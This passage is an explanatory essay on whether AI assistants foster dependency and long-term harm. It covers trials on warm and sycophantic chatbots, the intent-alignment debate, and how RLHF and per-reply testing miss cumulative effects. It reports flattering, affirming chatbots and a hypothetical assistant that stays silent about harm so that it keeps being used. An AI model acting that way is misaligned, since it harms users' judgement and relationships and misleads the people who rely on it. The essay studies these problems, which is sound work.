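| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting didn't rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23% in the top right-hand corner show what the researchers call signals of dependency. Many people given cold chatbots showed the same pattern, so this is not the share of people who get hooked on warm ones. The researchers estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or roughly 25% against 21%. When they compare people who discussed personal matters with a warm version to those who discussed politics with a cold one, the estimate is one extra case for every 11.

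Some of the sadness may also have been about the daily conversations coming to an end, rather than a sign that they did harm. It rose mainly in the last week, and people are often a little sad to finish something they have done every day for a month.

Four weeks of conversations with a warm chatbot had no measurable effect on people's emotional health, loneliness or social connections. People felt slightly better right after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over time. Those who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a separate group who had talked to the AI only once suggests that the gap arose because the political conversations did some good, rather than because the emotional ones did direct harm. This explanation is tentative because the researchers hadn't randomly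 assigned people between that group and the four-week study.

The version people found most engaging and grew most attached to was only moderately warm (λ = 0.5). Kirk and colleagues rated 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale and put the typical 2025 model at 0.28, which is closer to 0.5 than to any other level tested in the trial. Two-thirds of those who had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, while only 5% had used an app built for companionship.

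Wanting, in this sense, is almost the opposite of wishing to use the chatbot less. Someone who is sad to say goodbye and plans to find another AI companion doesn't regret anything yet. If they notice that they now enjoy the conversations less, they may come to regret them, or they may conclude that the novelty has worn off and the friendship has settled down, as human friendships do. Kirk and colleagues reject the idea that the friendship had merely settled down, because people also felt less understood by the AI as the month went on.

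### A higher standard for friends

A chatbot could also affect people's friendships without taking time away from them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 people in the United States. Some discussed personal problems with an AI in twelve conversations over three weeks. They were randomly assigned an AI that affirmed whatever they thought, a neutral one or one that challenged them. Another group had no AI.

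By the end, people with the affirming AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI, though they spent just as much time with others. The most likely reason is that they had begun to compare other people with the AI. People with the neutral AI felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, by a margin of 0.56 points. With the affirming AI, the margin was only 0.13. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with the affirming AI made people expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them.

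A fifth of a point on a seven-point scale is very little, and the neutral AI is an odd comparison, since few people would otherwise spend three weeks confiding in an AI that doesn't take their side. The researchers also chose topics in which the person was doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that the difference between the versions would matter. Flattery is a fault in each reply too, so the trial is only partly about good replies that add up to something bad. But a person's sister is not always easy to talk to, while the affirming AI was, and a faultless assistant would be too.

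Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 other people exchange a few messages with each of the three versions, and 54.6% said they would most want to keep talking to the affirming one. They chose it mainly because they found it the most understanding and the easiest to talk to, not because it gave better advice. These were first impressions, so it would be useful to know what the people who had spent three weeks with the affirming AI would have chosen, especially after learning how it had affected the way they saw their friends.

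### Does AI make people lonely, or do lonely people turn to AI?

Surveys often find that people who use AI heavily for company are lonelier than others, but many of them may have been lonely before they started. One questionnaire respondent in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* used AI "for support when no humans are available". Without the AI, that person would still have had no one to turn to at those times.

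Following people for longer gives slightly better evidence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so, and they had often come to use it more for companionship and to tell it more about themselves. Those most involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

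The strength of this chain is easy to work out. A person one standard deviation higher in intensity of use had 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and each standard deviation of contact went with about 0.14 of well-being. Multiplying the two gives

0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02

so the link through lost company amounts to about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Its direction is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured current chatbot use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so a person who had moved to a new city and lost their friends would produce the same numbers as one who had dropped their friends for a chatbot. Intensity of use at the first survey didn't directly predict well-being a year later once the researchers allowed for how people were doing at the start and how much they were using chatbots at the end.

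About a quarter of those who answered the second survey, 108 people, had stopped using Character.AI. Heavier users were less likely to have stopped, which could be a sign of compulsion or of enjoyment.

There is also evidence of benefit. Li and colleagues cite studies in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion, across a week of use. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, note that some users credit companion apps with easing their loneliness and even their suicidal thoughts. Such relief could matter more to someone in distress than any effect in these trials, and it would be wrong to dismiss it because it doesn't last. These benefits are also compatible with Kirk and colleagues' finding that conversations lifted people's mood but a month of them didn't improve their social lives.

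The deactivation experiment is the best evidence that AI use contributes to loneliness, because the people who stopped using AI were chosen at random. But its participants mostly used AI for work and errands and presumably had people they could ask instead. Someone with nobody to ask might have been lonelier during the two weeks without AI, and 8.8% of the written answers described worse or mixed social lives without it.

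### What counts as being unable to stop

Researchers who study compulsion mostly rely on questionnaires, and *Always Want to Use it for Everything* drew on several. People rate how far they agree with statements such as "I rely too much on AI chatbots", or that they feel anxious without one, become fully absorbed in using it or couldn't bear to lose it. Many of the items come from addiction research, where distress and absorption are warning signs. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up with people a year after a five-week trial of social and emotional AI use, and measured dependence, problematic use and loneliness separately.

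The dependence scales don't capture what people mean when they say they feel dependent on AI. In the young adults' questionnaire, 74 of the 290 regular AI chatbot users aged 18 to 25 said they felt dependent, yet their overall scores on every dependence scale were on the "disagree" side. At least half of the 74 didn't agree that they relied too much on AI, and most flatly rejected the idea that they couldn't bear to lose it. In their own words, they described their dependence as using AI several times a day, turning to it first for any question and handing over decisions. Very few used it for companionship. Session length didn't distinguish them from the other users, though laws on AI companions often focus on long sessions.

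"Too much" comes closest to regret on these scales, since it means the person would prefer less. On that evidence, many young people who call themselves dependent are fairly content with their dependence, but others clearly aren't. One had noticed "an unhealthy habit of using it for mental and emotional health". Another knew that a chatbot's answer wouldn't help them later, but used it anyway to "just get it over with".

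The wish to stop is clearer in *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), an interview study of computing students. Several described a cycle in which they used AI for an assignment, felt ashamed, resolved not to do it again, and then did it again. One compared it to addictions to drugs, alcohol and sex. Another said, "I have no other choice but to use this." These students wanted to use AI less but kept using it, so on the face of it they meet the definition of compulsive use.

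Their reasons are mixed, however. The student who described the cycle went back to AI because an assignment was due. Extra time might help that student stop, but it might not help someone who can't stop on a free evening. Students may also regret using AI for different reasons. One may regret it because they can no longer write a program, and another may be ashamed because they think their classmates would look down on them. That shame might vanish if everyone else admitted to doing the same.

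Clinical definitions are stricter. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) counts use as compulsive if the person has impaired control over it and either puts it ahead of other activities or continues despite recognising that it does harm. Of 185 reports of harm, 24 (13%) met this definition. The share was 21% when people reported their own experience and 4% when they reported someone else's, perhaps because a struggle to stop is hard to see from outside. Because these figures come from people who came forward about harm, they can't show how common compulsive use is among users in general.

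*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) divides such cases into escapist role-play, companions that stand in for people, and "epistemic rabbit holes", where the attraction is finding things out. It warns against treating everyday habits as illnesses, but also against leaving real problems undiagnosed. The distinction is useful because someone who stays up late asking about the Roman army isn't necessarily lonely, and may need different help from someone who uses a chatbot as a companion.

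Conversation records don't rely on people judging their own behaviour, as questionnaires do. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations donated to research by 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They treat emotional reliance on an AI as acceptable in itself, and count it as overreliance only when it becomes compulsive, crowds out other support or weakens the person's independence. They found at least one overreliant behaviour in 63.2% of the conversations, but signs of harm to the person or their relationships in only 10.5%.

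The first figure counts every conversation with even one instance of such a behaviour, but fewer than one in ten individual messages contained one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend responding to recurring patterns rather than isolated signs. However, their records were often too short to show how a pattern develops. Among the 63 people whose records had usable dates, half had records covering less than about two and a half hours from first message to last. A reader of the transcripts also can't tell that someone wanted to stop unless that person told the chatbot.

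### Measuring use that people don't want

Economists can estimate unwanted use without asking people whether they are addicted. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) developed the method for social media, using a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults.

In one part of the experiment, researchers paid people to use social media less for a limited time. People kept using it less after the payments ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming, meaning that using it today makes a person want it more tomorrow. In the other part, people could set limits on their own future screen time. Many people did, and their use fell substantially. Someone who expected to make good choices later would have no reason to set a limit, so these people expected to use social media more than they wanted to.

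Allcott and colleagues then built a model of how people choose and used it to predict how much the same people would use social media if they had no self-control problems. If U is actual use and U* is that prediction, the share of use that comes from self-control problems is

(U − U*) / U

In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song put this share at about one-third. For someone who spends 90 minutes a day on social media, that would mean about 30 minutes they would rather not spend. The figure depends on the model as well as the experiment, because it involves predicting how people would behave in a situation nobody has observed. People also gave little thought to how habits form and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. Counting the people who set limits would therefore miss some who need them.

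The estimate can't be carried over to AI, because people open a social media app largely to see what is there, while they usually open an assistant to get something done. Lapses of willpower surely didn't account for a third of the programmer's requests. But the same method could be used to study AI. None of the AI trials above let people set limits on their own future use, which would have shown directly whether they wanted less. The deactivation experiment came closest to the first part of the method, since it paid people to stop for a while and then checked whether they went back, but the result was unclear.

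Seeing who sets limits would probably be a good way to find people like the one who opens a chatbot at two in the morning after deciding not to, and who would have blocked it at midnight if they could. The computing students might also set limits, then remove them the night before a deadline. This method would be much worse at finding people like the programmer, who wanted each function just as much the day before as when they asked for it, and so would have seen no reason in January to set a limit.

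## Does the pattern show that intent alignment is not enough?

The programmer would have seen no reason to limit their use of the assistant, because they wanted every function it wrote. That makes them a good test of whether an AI can try to do what its principal wants, do it well, and still leave that person worse off. The argument that it can is short:

1. An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants it to do.
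2. At each request, the programmer wants the function they ask for.
3. The assistant tries to write that function, and succeeds.
4. After a year the programmer is worse off, by their own judgement, than if they had used the assistant less or differently.
5. So an AI can be intent-aligned and competent and still leave its principal worse off.

The argument only requires such a year to be possible, not common. Its weak point is that it treats an assistant aligned with each request as aligned with the programmer. An assistant that tries to write each function meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if the requests contain everything the programmer wants from it.

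Suppose a bookkeeper pays every bill a shop owner forwards, in full and on time, and never mentions that at this rate the account will be empty by June. The owner wanted each bill paid. But if the bookkeeper foresaw this and said nothing, few people would say the bookkeeper was trying to do what the owner wanted.

The conclusion that intent alignment is not enough holds in one version of the programmer's story, where the assistant warns the programmer, who carries on anyway. But in that version, it is doubtful that the AI has failed at anything.

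### What does the programmer want?

People want things at several levels at once. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments about who one is, and abstract values. It cites research showing that people often keep the same goal while changing the actions they use to reach it. Wanting a function may therefore be like wanting a taxi, which people mostly want because they need to get somewhere.

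For the programmer, "what the principal wants" could mean the task, the project behind it, or how they want their life to go.

| What "wants" refers to | What the programmer wants | Was the assistant trying to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task | A function that works | Yes |
| The project | An app they can repair when it breaks | Only as far as good functions help |
| Their life | More free time, while still being able to work alone | Nothing it did suggests so |

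If "wants" refers throughout to what the programmer wants from the task, the argument is valid but unsurprising. People can regret getting what they asked for, such as a window that a builder put exactly where they requested. If "wants" refers throughout to what the programmer wants for their life, writing the functions doesn't show that the assistant was aligned. The argument seems both valid and alarming only if the word changes meaning halfway.

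In the discussion below *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano explained that by "want" he meant a "hard-to-define idealization", which is broader than wanting the task done. He thought this was close to ordinary English. If someone trying to help me get what I want fails to notice or mention something that would completely change my mind, we would normally say they had made a mistake.

However, an aligned assistant does not necessarily have to look after the programmer's whole life. The definition concerns what the principal wants the AI to do, which is narrower than everything the principal wants. A diner who is trying to lose weight may not want the waiter to bring it up. Likewise, the programmer may want to keep their skills but consider that their own business.

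Researchers who want AI to serve people's longer-term interests admit that this choice is open. Anderson and colleagues point out that learning from people's preferences doesn't settle which preferences count or over what period. Denton and colleagues want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over how long and by which values, and they warn against replacing momentary preferences with one fixed idea of long-term welfare. The choice is easier in a test than with real users, because the test's designers can specify which preference counts. In the scenarios of *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, and the instructions label the goal as the user's genuine objective.

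### Apples, oranges and functions

The argument also leaves out the distinction between what philosophers call the *de dicto* and *de re* readings of "trying to do what H wants". Christiano imagines an assistant who buys apples for a person, H, who prefers oranges. On the *de dicto* reading, the assistant is aligned because they are trying to do whatever H wants, even though they are wrong about what that is. On the *de re* reading, the assistant would have to be trying to get oranges, the particular thing H wants, so they are not aligned.

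In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano chooses the *de dicto* reading. He considers the other reading defensible but likes it less, because it brings in many more problems that he thinks are less urgent and likely to need different methods.

A machine that fetches apples for everybody would do what an apple lover wants, but it wouldn't be trying to do what they want, since it would bring the same apples to someone who hates them. Similarly, an AI that simply completes requests does the particular thing the programmer wants each time, without aiming at what the programmer wants. The argument's third premise, that the assistant tries to write each function and succeeds, is true of such an AI. But the first premise requires an AI that does aim at what the programmer wants, and so would behave differently if it learned that the programmer wanted something else.

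An AI with that aim would also try to find out. Christiano says it should decide whether to ask a question by weighing how much the decision matters to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. In the model of the programmer's year, a sincere assistant could do this weighing and still never ask. In the version where delegating does harm, the programmer loses a net 2 hours on each delegated function. Suppose asking takes 2 minutes, and the assistant sees a 1% chance that this version is true and that a question would persuade the programmer to stop delegating.

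- For one function, the question is worth 1% of 2 hours, or 1.2 minutes. That is less than it costs, so the assistant doesn't ask.
- For 500 functions, the programmer stands to lose nearly 1,000 hours. The question is worth 1% of that, or almost 10 hours, and it still takes 2 minutes.

An assistant that considers each function separately will decide 500 times to say nothing. It brackets narrowly on the programmer's behalf, just as the programmer does. If it considered the whole year instead, it would ask the programmer once, early on.

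The programmer's answer would depend partly on how the assistant asked. According to Kanwal and Tran, asking people about their preferences helps create those preferences. In one well-known experiment, people liked a medical treatment better when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die, though the odds were identical. The programmer might say yes to "Would you like to stay in practice?" and no to "Shall I leave this one to you, although it will take an hour longer?" Both answers would be sincere, so even an assistant that asks may have to decide which to act on.

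### Three versions of the year

Suppose first that the assistant never notices that the programmer is losing the ability to work alone. A defender of intent alignment will call this a failure of competence. Like the assistant that bought apples, this one meant well but knew too little. Although it was good at writing functions, it didn't understand how they were affecting the programmer.

This is a reasonable answer, but it sets a high standard for competence. Researchers don't yet know how quickly experienced people lose skills when they use AI, so an assistant that doesn't know either is no worse informed than anyone else. If an AI must know such things to count as competent, then it is true only by definition that a competent, aligned AI will never harm its principal through ignorance.

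It also matters whether the assistant kept track of how the programmer was doing. If it did but misread the signs, it made an honest mistake. If it could easily have checked and never did, that is some evidence that it wasn't trying to do what the programmer wanted.

In another version, the assistant notices and says nothing. The defender can say that the assistant's intent was bad, because it knew something that would probably have changed the programmer's mind but kept writing functions.

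On Christiano's account, though, whether the assistant was aligned depends on why it kept quiet, which the transcript wouldn't show. If it thought the programmer wouldn't want to be told, it made a mistake while still trying to help. If it kept quiet because a programmer who practised more would use it less, it wasn't aligned.

Christiano admits that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI. One can't simply infer an AI's motive from what its training rewarded. He notes that evolution selected humans for having many descendants, but that isn't what humans are trying to achieve. A defender who calls the silence a failure of intent may well be right, but would have trouble proving it.

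In the hardest version, the assistant warns the programmer about the pattern. In March it points out that it has written the last two hundred functions, reminds the programmer that they once mentioned wanting to be able to work alone, and explains that people tend to lose skills they don't practise. It offers to leave the next function to them. The programmer thanks it, says there is a deadline on Friday, and asks for the function. They give much the same answer in May and September, and in December they regret having had the assistant write so much of their code.

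Neither of the defender's explanations works here. The assistant understood what was happening, and it told the programmer everything it knew. Even on a fairly broad reading of "wants", the programmer wanted it to keep writing functions, and it did. If nothing else is missing, all the premises are true and the conclusion follows.

People can hear a warning without really foreseeing what it describes, so the warning doesn't show that this programmer made an informed trade, which would put the case outside the pattern. In Herrnstein and colleagues' last experiment, a hint about delayed effects helped few people, and the programmer is in the same position. The programmer may have doubted the warning, since delegating saved an hour each time. Or they may have believed it and planned to start practising the next week, and putting it off for any one week would have done very little harm.

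Someone who keeps meaning to practise and never does may want more from the assistant than a reminder. If so, an assistant that accepts "not this week" for the thirtieth time has misunderstood what they want, and the defender of intent alignment can again attribute the failure to the assistant's lack of competence. The remaining case is the programmer who understood the warning, preferred to save time, and later changed their mind.

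It is hard to say what the AI did wrong in that case. Suppose a neighbour drives you to work every morning. In spring they remark that you used to cycle and now get out of breath on the stairs, and they offer to help you get the bike out. You say you're running late, so they drive you. By winter you wish you had cycled. You might think a close friend would have pushed harder, but you would hardly deny that the neighbour was trying to do what you wanted. The neighbour may still share some of the responsibility.

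An intent-aligned and competent AI can leave its principal worse off, but this is a weaker criticism of intent alignment than it first appears. Any helper who lets an adult turn down good advice can do the same. To rule out this outcome completely, the assistant would sometimes have to act against a well-informed person's wishes, and then it would no longer be intent-aligned.

### Protecting abilities nobody asked it to protect

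Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI should protect people's agency as a separate goal, whatever those people currently intend. By agency they mean, roughly, having good options in future and being able to carry them out. They were writing about AI far more capable than people, but the programmer's loss fits their definition, because a job without AI tools is no longer a real option.

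Their measure of a person's agency at time t adds up the value f of each goal g still open to them, taking into account how able they are to reach it:

F(t) = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + …

Suppose that in January finishing the app is worth 5 to the programmer and being able to work without AI is worth 4, for a total of 9. By December these values are 8 and 2. The total is now 10, so the year counts as an improvement.

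To stop a gain on one goal from excusing a loss on another, Mitelut and colleagues multiply the value of any goal that has shrunk by a penalty weight, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 0.25, the year scores 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.5. That is less than the 9 for leaving things as they were, so the year now counts as a loss. The researchers don't fix the size of the penalty, and they allow for one so severe that no economic gain could make up for the lost option. (The numbers here are invented.)

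Mitelut and colleagues expect the reply that what anyone wants already includes keeping their agency. A person who asks an AI to cure cancer presumably also wants it not to take away people's control over their lives. They answer that this goal is too important to leave implicit. Their best reason is that people can feel in control when they aren't. Such people won't object to help that weakens them, so an AI that relies on their judgements may never learn to avoid giving it.

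That would explain why the programmer approved of every function. But it shows only that an AI may have trouble learning what people want, and Christiano already counts clarifying the phrase "what H wants" as part of the alignment problem. It doesn't show that an AI that had learned what people want would still weaken their abilities against their wishes.

The penalty also requires somebody to decide which goals promote a person's well-being, because the formula counts only those. People who have forgotten long division, for example, have lost an ability but don't mind. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to make more of these judgements, because people often can't predict the effects. An assistant built this way might have spared the programmer their regret in December, but it would have done so by giving less weight to the answers they gave in March, May and September.

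### Does "competence" make the problem sound smaller?

Someone who defends intent alignment by blaming competence may be right and still give the wrong impression of how much the problem matters. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, raised this worry in 2018 in the discussion of Christiano's post. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had praised the post for separating motivation, which means getting an AI to try to do what we want, from competence, which means making it able to. Shah liked that this put the main urgent difficulty under motivation, since an AI that is trying to help can still make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction.

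Dai found the separation useful but objected that it moved some crucial problems into "competence" and implied that they could wait. A well-meaning AI could offer people options that are "irresistible to some parts of our motivational systems", such as stronger forms of video game and social media addiction. It could also produce arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, or give people new powers faster than their moral judgement could adapt. Dai accepted that some of this would happen without AI, but expected AI to make it much worse.

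Christiano agreed that the problem was real, and that it was a bad idea to set research priorities by choosing a definition. He said he shouldn't have written that the problems his definition leaves out were much less urgent. He still gave them lower priority, on the basis of a rough calculation. He put the chance of clearly superhuman AI within about twenty years at more than a third, and guessed that misaligned AI would then destroy about 20% of the future's value. That comes to

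⅓ × 20% ÷ 20 years ≈ 0.3% a year

and he thought that work on how people's values change would do perhaps a tenth as much good for the same effort. Dai considered the two dangers about equally large.

Dai and Christiano disagreed less about what to do. Dai estimated that about twenty people were working full-time on AI motivation and nobody on this problem. Even if the danger were a tenth of that from AI motivation, it would justify two people, and Christiano was happy with a ratio of ten to one.

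Both were estimating threats to humanity's future, and a programmer's lost hours wouldn't show up in such a calculation. Their estimates therefore don't help much in deciding how much effort developers should put into preventing ordinary regret.

Shah's replies bear more directly on assistants. An advanced AI could learn from history that people dislike having their weaknesses exploited, and so at least hesitate before offering them something irresistible. Shah thought that sufficiently narrow systems could not avoid such problems in general, and that the short-term work should focus on the people who deploy them. Shah also doubted that a purely technical solution could add much. If the solution matches what the user would want on reflection, a well-motivated AI would provide it anyway. If it doesn't, it is hard to see where the AI would get its instructions or why anyone would use it.

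Dai answered that an AI can want to help without knowing how. Dai suggested, among other things, an AI that is at least as good at philosophical questions as at technical ones. Its user could ask whether access to some technology was likely to corrupt them, and how to avoid that while still benefiting from it. The programmer could have asked their assistant a similar question in January, but an assistant that writes excellent code may not have a good answer.

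To help the programmer, an AI would need to understand how a person changes over many months, and it can get much better at code without getting any better at that. This is the best reason to be careful with the word "competence", which implies that the next, more capable model will solve the problem.

Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) still lists unintentional manipulation of people by AI among the problems that need more attention. Dai's *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues that company leaders are unlikely to release an AI while it has an unsolved problem they understand, but may well release one whose problems are hard to see. The programmer's decline was harder to see than crashing code, and even the programmer had trouble noticing it.

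## Do training and testing miss what builds up over many requests?

A company can fix an assistant that writes crashing code because its tests detect the crash. The programmer's assistant would have passed such tests all year, since they don't measure what the programmer can still do alone. The ratings used to train an assistant have a similar gap, because people give them right after reading a response. Researchers have proposed several fixes, and the ones they have tried can catch a single answer that turns out badly later, but would mostly miss harm that comes only from many answers together.

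### How a rating becomes a training signal

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text, then tune it to be useful. For years the main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

1. The model writes two responses to the same conversation.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict them. It takes in a conversation and a response and gives the response a score.
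4. The first model writes more responses, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give the mathematics of the third step as Meta used it for the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Let x be the conversation so far, y₁ the response the person chose and y₂ the one they rejected. The preference model scores them r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), and training tries to make this quantity small:

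loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If the chosen response scores one point higher than the other, the preference model gives the person's choice a 73% probability, and the loss is about 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is about 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable.

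Everything in this formula exists at the moment of the choice, so an effect that appears three weeks later can influence the choice only if the rater guesses it is coming. A rater who believes programmers should practise might mark down a complete function. But the rater sees only one conversation, often a stranger's, and can't tell whether this is the person's first function this year or their four-hundredth. Developers can also reward code automatically for passing tests, which removes the guesswork about whether it runs but still doesn't account for later effects.

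The formula also depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same number to both doesn't change the loss. People's choices therefore show which response is better in a given situation, but not whether the situation itself is better or worse than it was last month. In the programmer's year, work by hand and work with the assistant both slowed down, but work with the assistant was still faster, so a rater would have made the same choice in December as in January.

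Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also use other training material, such as examples generated from written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central role.

### When separate scores add up

Suppose someone asks an assistant to convert forty recipes from ounces to grams. Converting one recipe doesn't change the value of converting another, so separate scores for the forty conversions add up to the value of the whole job. That sum is wrong when one response changes the value of later ones.

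Imagine someone who has moved to Spain and has ten letters to write in Spanish. The assistant can either write each letter or correct the person's own draft. The person rates every result out of 10, taking their own effort into account. A letter from the assistant always gets an 8. A corrected draft gets only a 6 at first, but each one the person writes raises the next rating by a point, up to 10. (The numbers are invented.)

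| | Letters 1 to 5 | Letters 6 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes every letter | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 80 |
| The assistant corrects every draft | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 90 |

On the first letter, the assistant's version scores 8 against 6 for the person's own. If the assistant writes it, the person gets no practice, so the scores are the same for each of the next nine letters. The ten comparisons favour the assistant's letters by 20 points in total, yet a person who chooses them every time ends up 10 points behind where they would have been had they written all ten themselves.

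In symbols, let sₜ be the person's Spanish at letter t if the assistant has written all the earlier ones, and s′ₜ their Spanish if it has corrected drafts instead. The comparisons add up to

Σ [r(sₜ, write) − r(sₜ, correct)]

while the real difference between the two histories is

Σ r(sₜ, write) − Σ r(s′ₜ, correct)

These are equal if sₜ and s′ₜ are the same at every step, or differ only in ways that don't affect the scores. They are equal for the recipes but not for the letters.

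Reinforcement learning can handle this kind of problem. A chess algorithm chooses the action a that maximises r(s, a) + V(s_next), where r is the immediate reward and V is the value of everything that can follow from the position the move leads to. It may therefore pass up a capture now for a better position later. RLHF on single responses leaves V out. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) calls this set-up a "contextual bandit", the standard term for a problem where the learner sees a situation, acts once and collects a reward, with no account of how the action changes the next situation. To include V when training an assistant, developers would need to know what happens to people after the response.

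Some researchers have trained assistants on whole conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* compares assistants that practised entire conversations with simulated users against one that learned from single responses to real users. The longer practice consistently matched or beat single-response training only when the simulator behaved enough like a person.

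Longer tests find more faults. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks assistants' replies against a set of design requirements. In 45.9% of cases where the first reply met the requirement, a later one broke it within the next three exchanges. But these are still faults in particular replies, and a longer test only gives the assistant more chances to make them. An assistant that wrote ten excellent letters would pass, even if the user later regretted asking for all ten. A language model also wrote the later user messages, so the test can't measure lasting effects on real people.

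### What Anthropic's data show

The largest study of real conversations is relevant to both ratings and testing. Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, they used Claude models to analyze the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on their potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The grades describe potential because a transcript seldom shows what someone really values or did next.

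Severe potential was rare, appearing in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. Even at 1 in 1,300, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

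We can learn little from these rates about people like the programmer, because the researchers screened out purely technical conversations and used a definition of disempowerment that excludes most lost skills. The closest match to the programmer's year is a group of conversations in which people had Claude write their romantic messages. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, they asked what to say, sent Claude's text with few or no changes, and came back for the next message.

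Sharma and colleagues studied how conversations with the potential to distort a person's actions developed. Most commonly, the pattern was stable, and people returned for help with each decision without handing over increasingly important ones. A substantial number of conversations did escalate. A monitor that looked only for escalation would miss the stable conversations, even if the person was losing the habit of deciding what to say.

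The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three types of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when the conversation showed that a person had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. It stayed high when people had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them.

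People may like such conversations until they see the consequences, but these ratings don't establish that. The researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify the second group, so its low ratings partly reflect how the group was chosen. People also rated whole conversations, and those who bother to rate may be unusual. It is safer to conclude that a developer who trained on these ratings would tend to reward the flagged conversations, except where the consequences arrived before the person gave a rating.

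The study couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, because privacy restrictions limited it to single transcripts. If someone asked for help with a message to their sister every day, in a new conversation each time, their requests would look like mild ones from many different people. The study found that flagged conversations became more common among rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025. But without links between conversations, it couldn't show whether individuals were relying on Claude more heavily or different people had started to send ratings.

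### Does a preference model push people towards dependence?

Ratings affect training only through the preference model, so Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model directly. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that ended with the user inviting a disempowering reply, for instance by asking the AI to make a moral judgement for them. They kept the 360 that most often led to such a reply. For each, they sampled 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another model judged which were disempowering.

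They then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N gives the preference model more influence. The share of disempowering replies among those kept should therefore rise with N if the model tends to score them higher than other replies, and fall if it tends to score them lower.

The share hardly changed, so this preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, had no strong effect in either direction. That is better than the thumbs data would suggest, but training with this model would do little to remove such replies. The judging was noisy and sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, so the real effect may be smaller than the one the researchers measured.

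The test also covered only the last reply in each conversation. A preference model that passed it perfectly could still approve each of the programmer's functions. Anthropic says its current safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss what emerges over time. It suggests studying each user's interactions as a whole instead.

### Is this a general blind spot?

Two papers from late 2026 argue that the problem goes well beyond one company. In November, Denton and colleagues called it "alignment myopia", a focus on what people prefer in the moment with too little attention to what follows. They argue that the benefits of AI tend to arrive while people are still giving ratings, and the harms tend to come later. Ratings therefore reflect relief from mental effort, comfort and a sense of competence, but miss weaker judgement or less patience with other people.

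They extend the criticism to Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI judges responses against written principles, replacing some of the human ratings. If the AI still judges one response at a time, adding a principle about the user's long-term interests gives it no more information about the user's past year than a human rater has.

The point about ratings follows from how training works, and would hold even if AI never harmed anyone. Whether assistants trained this way cause lasting harm is a separate question. Denton and colleagues review other people's evidence on that, some of which comes from interviews or very short experiments. They also say training is only one of several causes.

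Li and colleagues, writing in October, are more concerned with testing. They define "trajectory neglect" as underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. The specific mistake is inferring that a system is safe for sustained use because testers found no unacceptable response in a sample. Sampling long conversations doesn't fix this if evaluators grade only the final answer.

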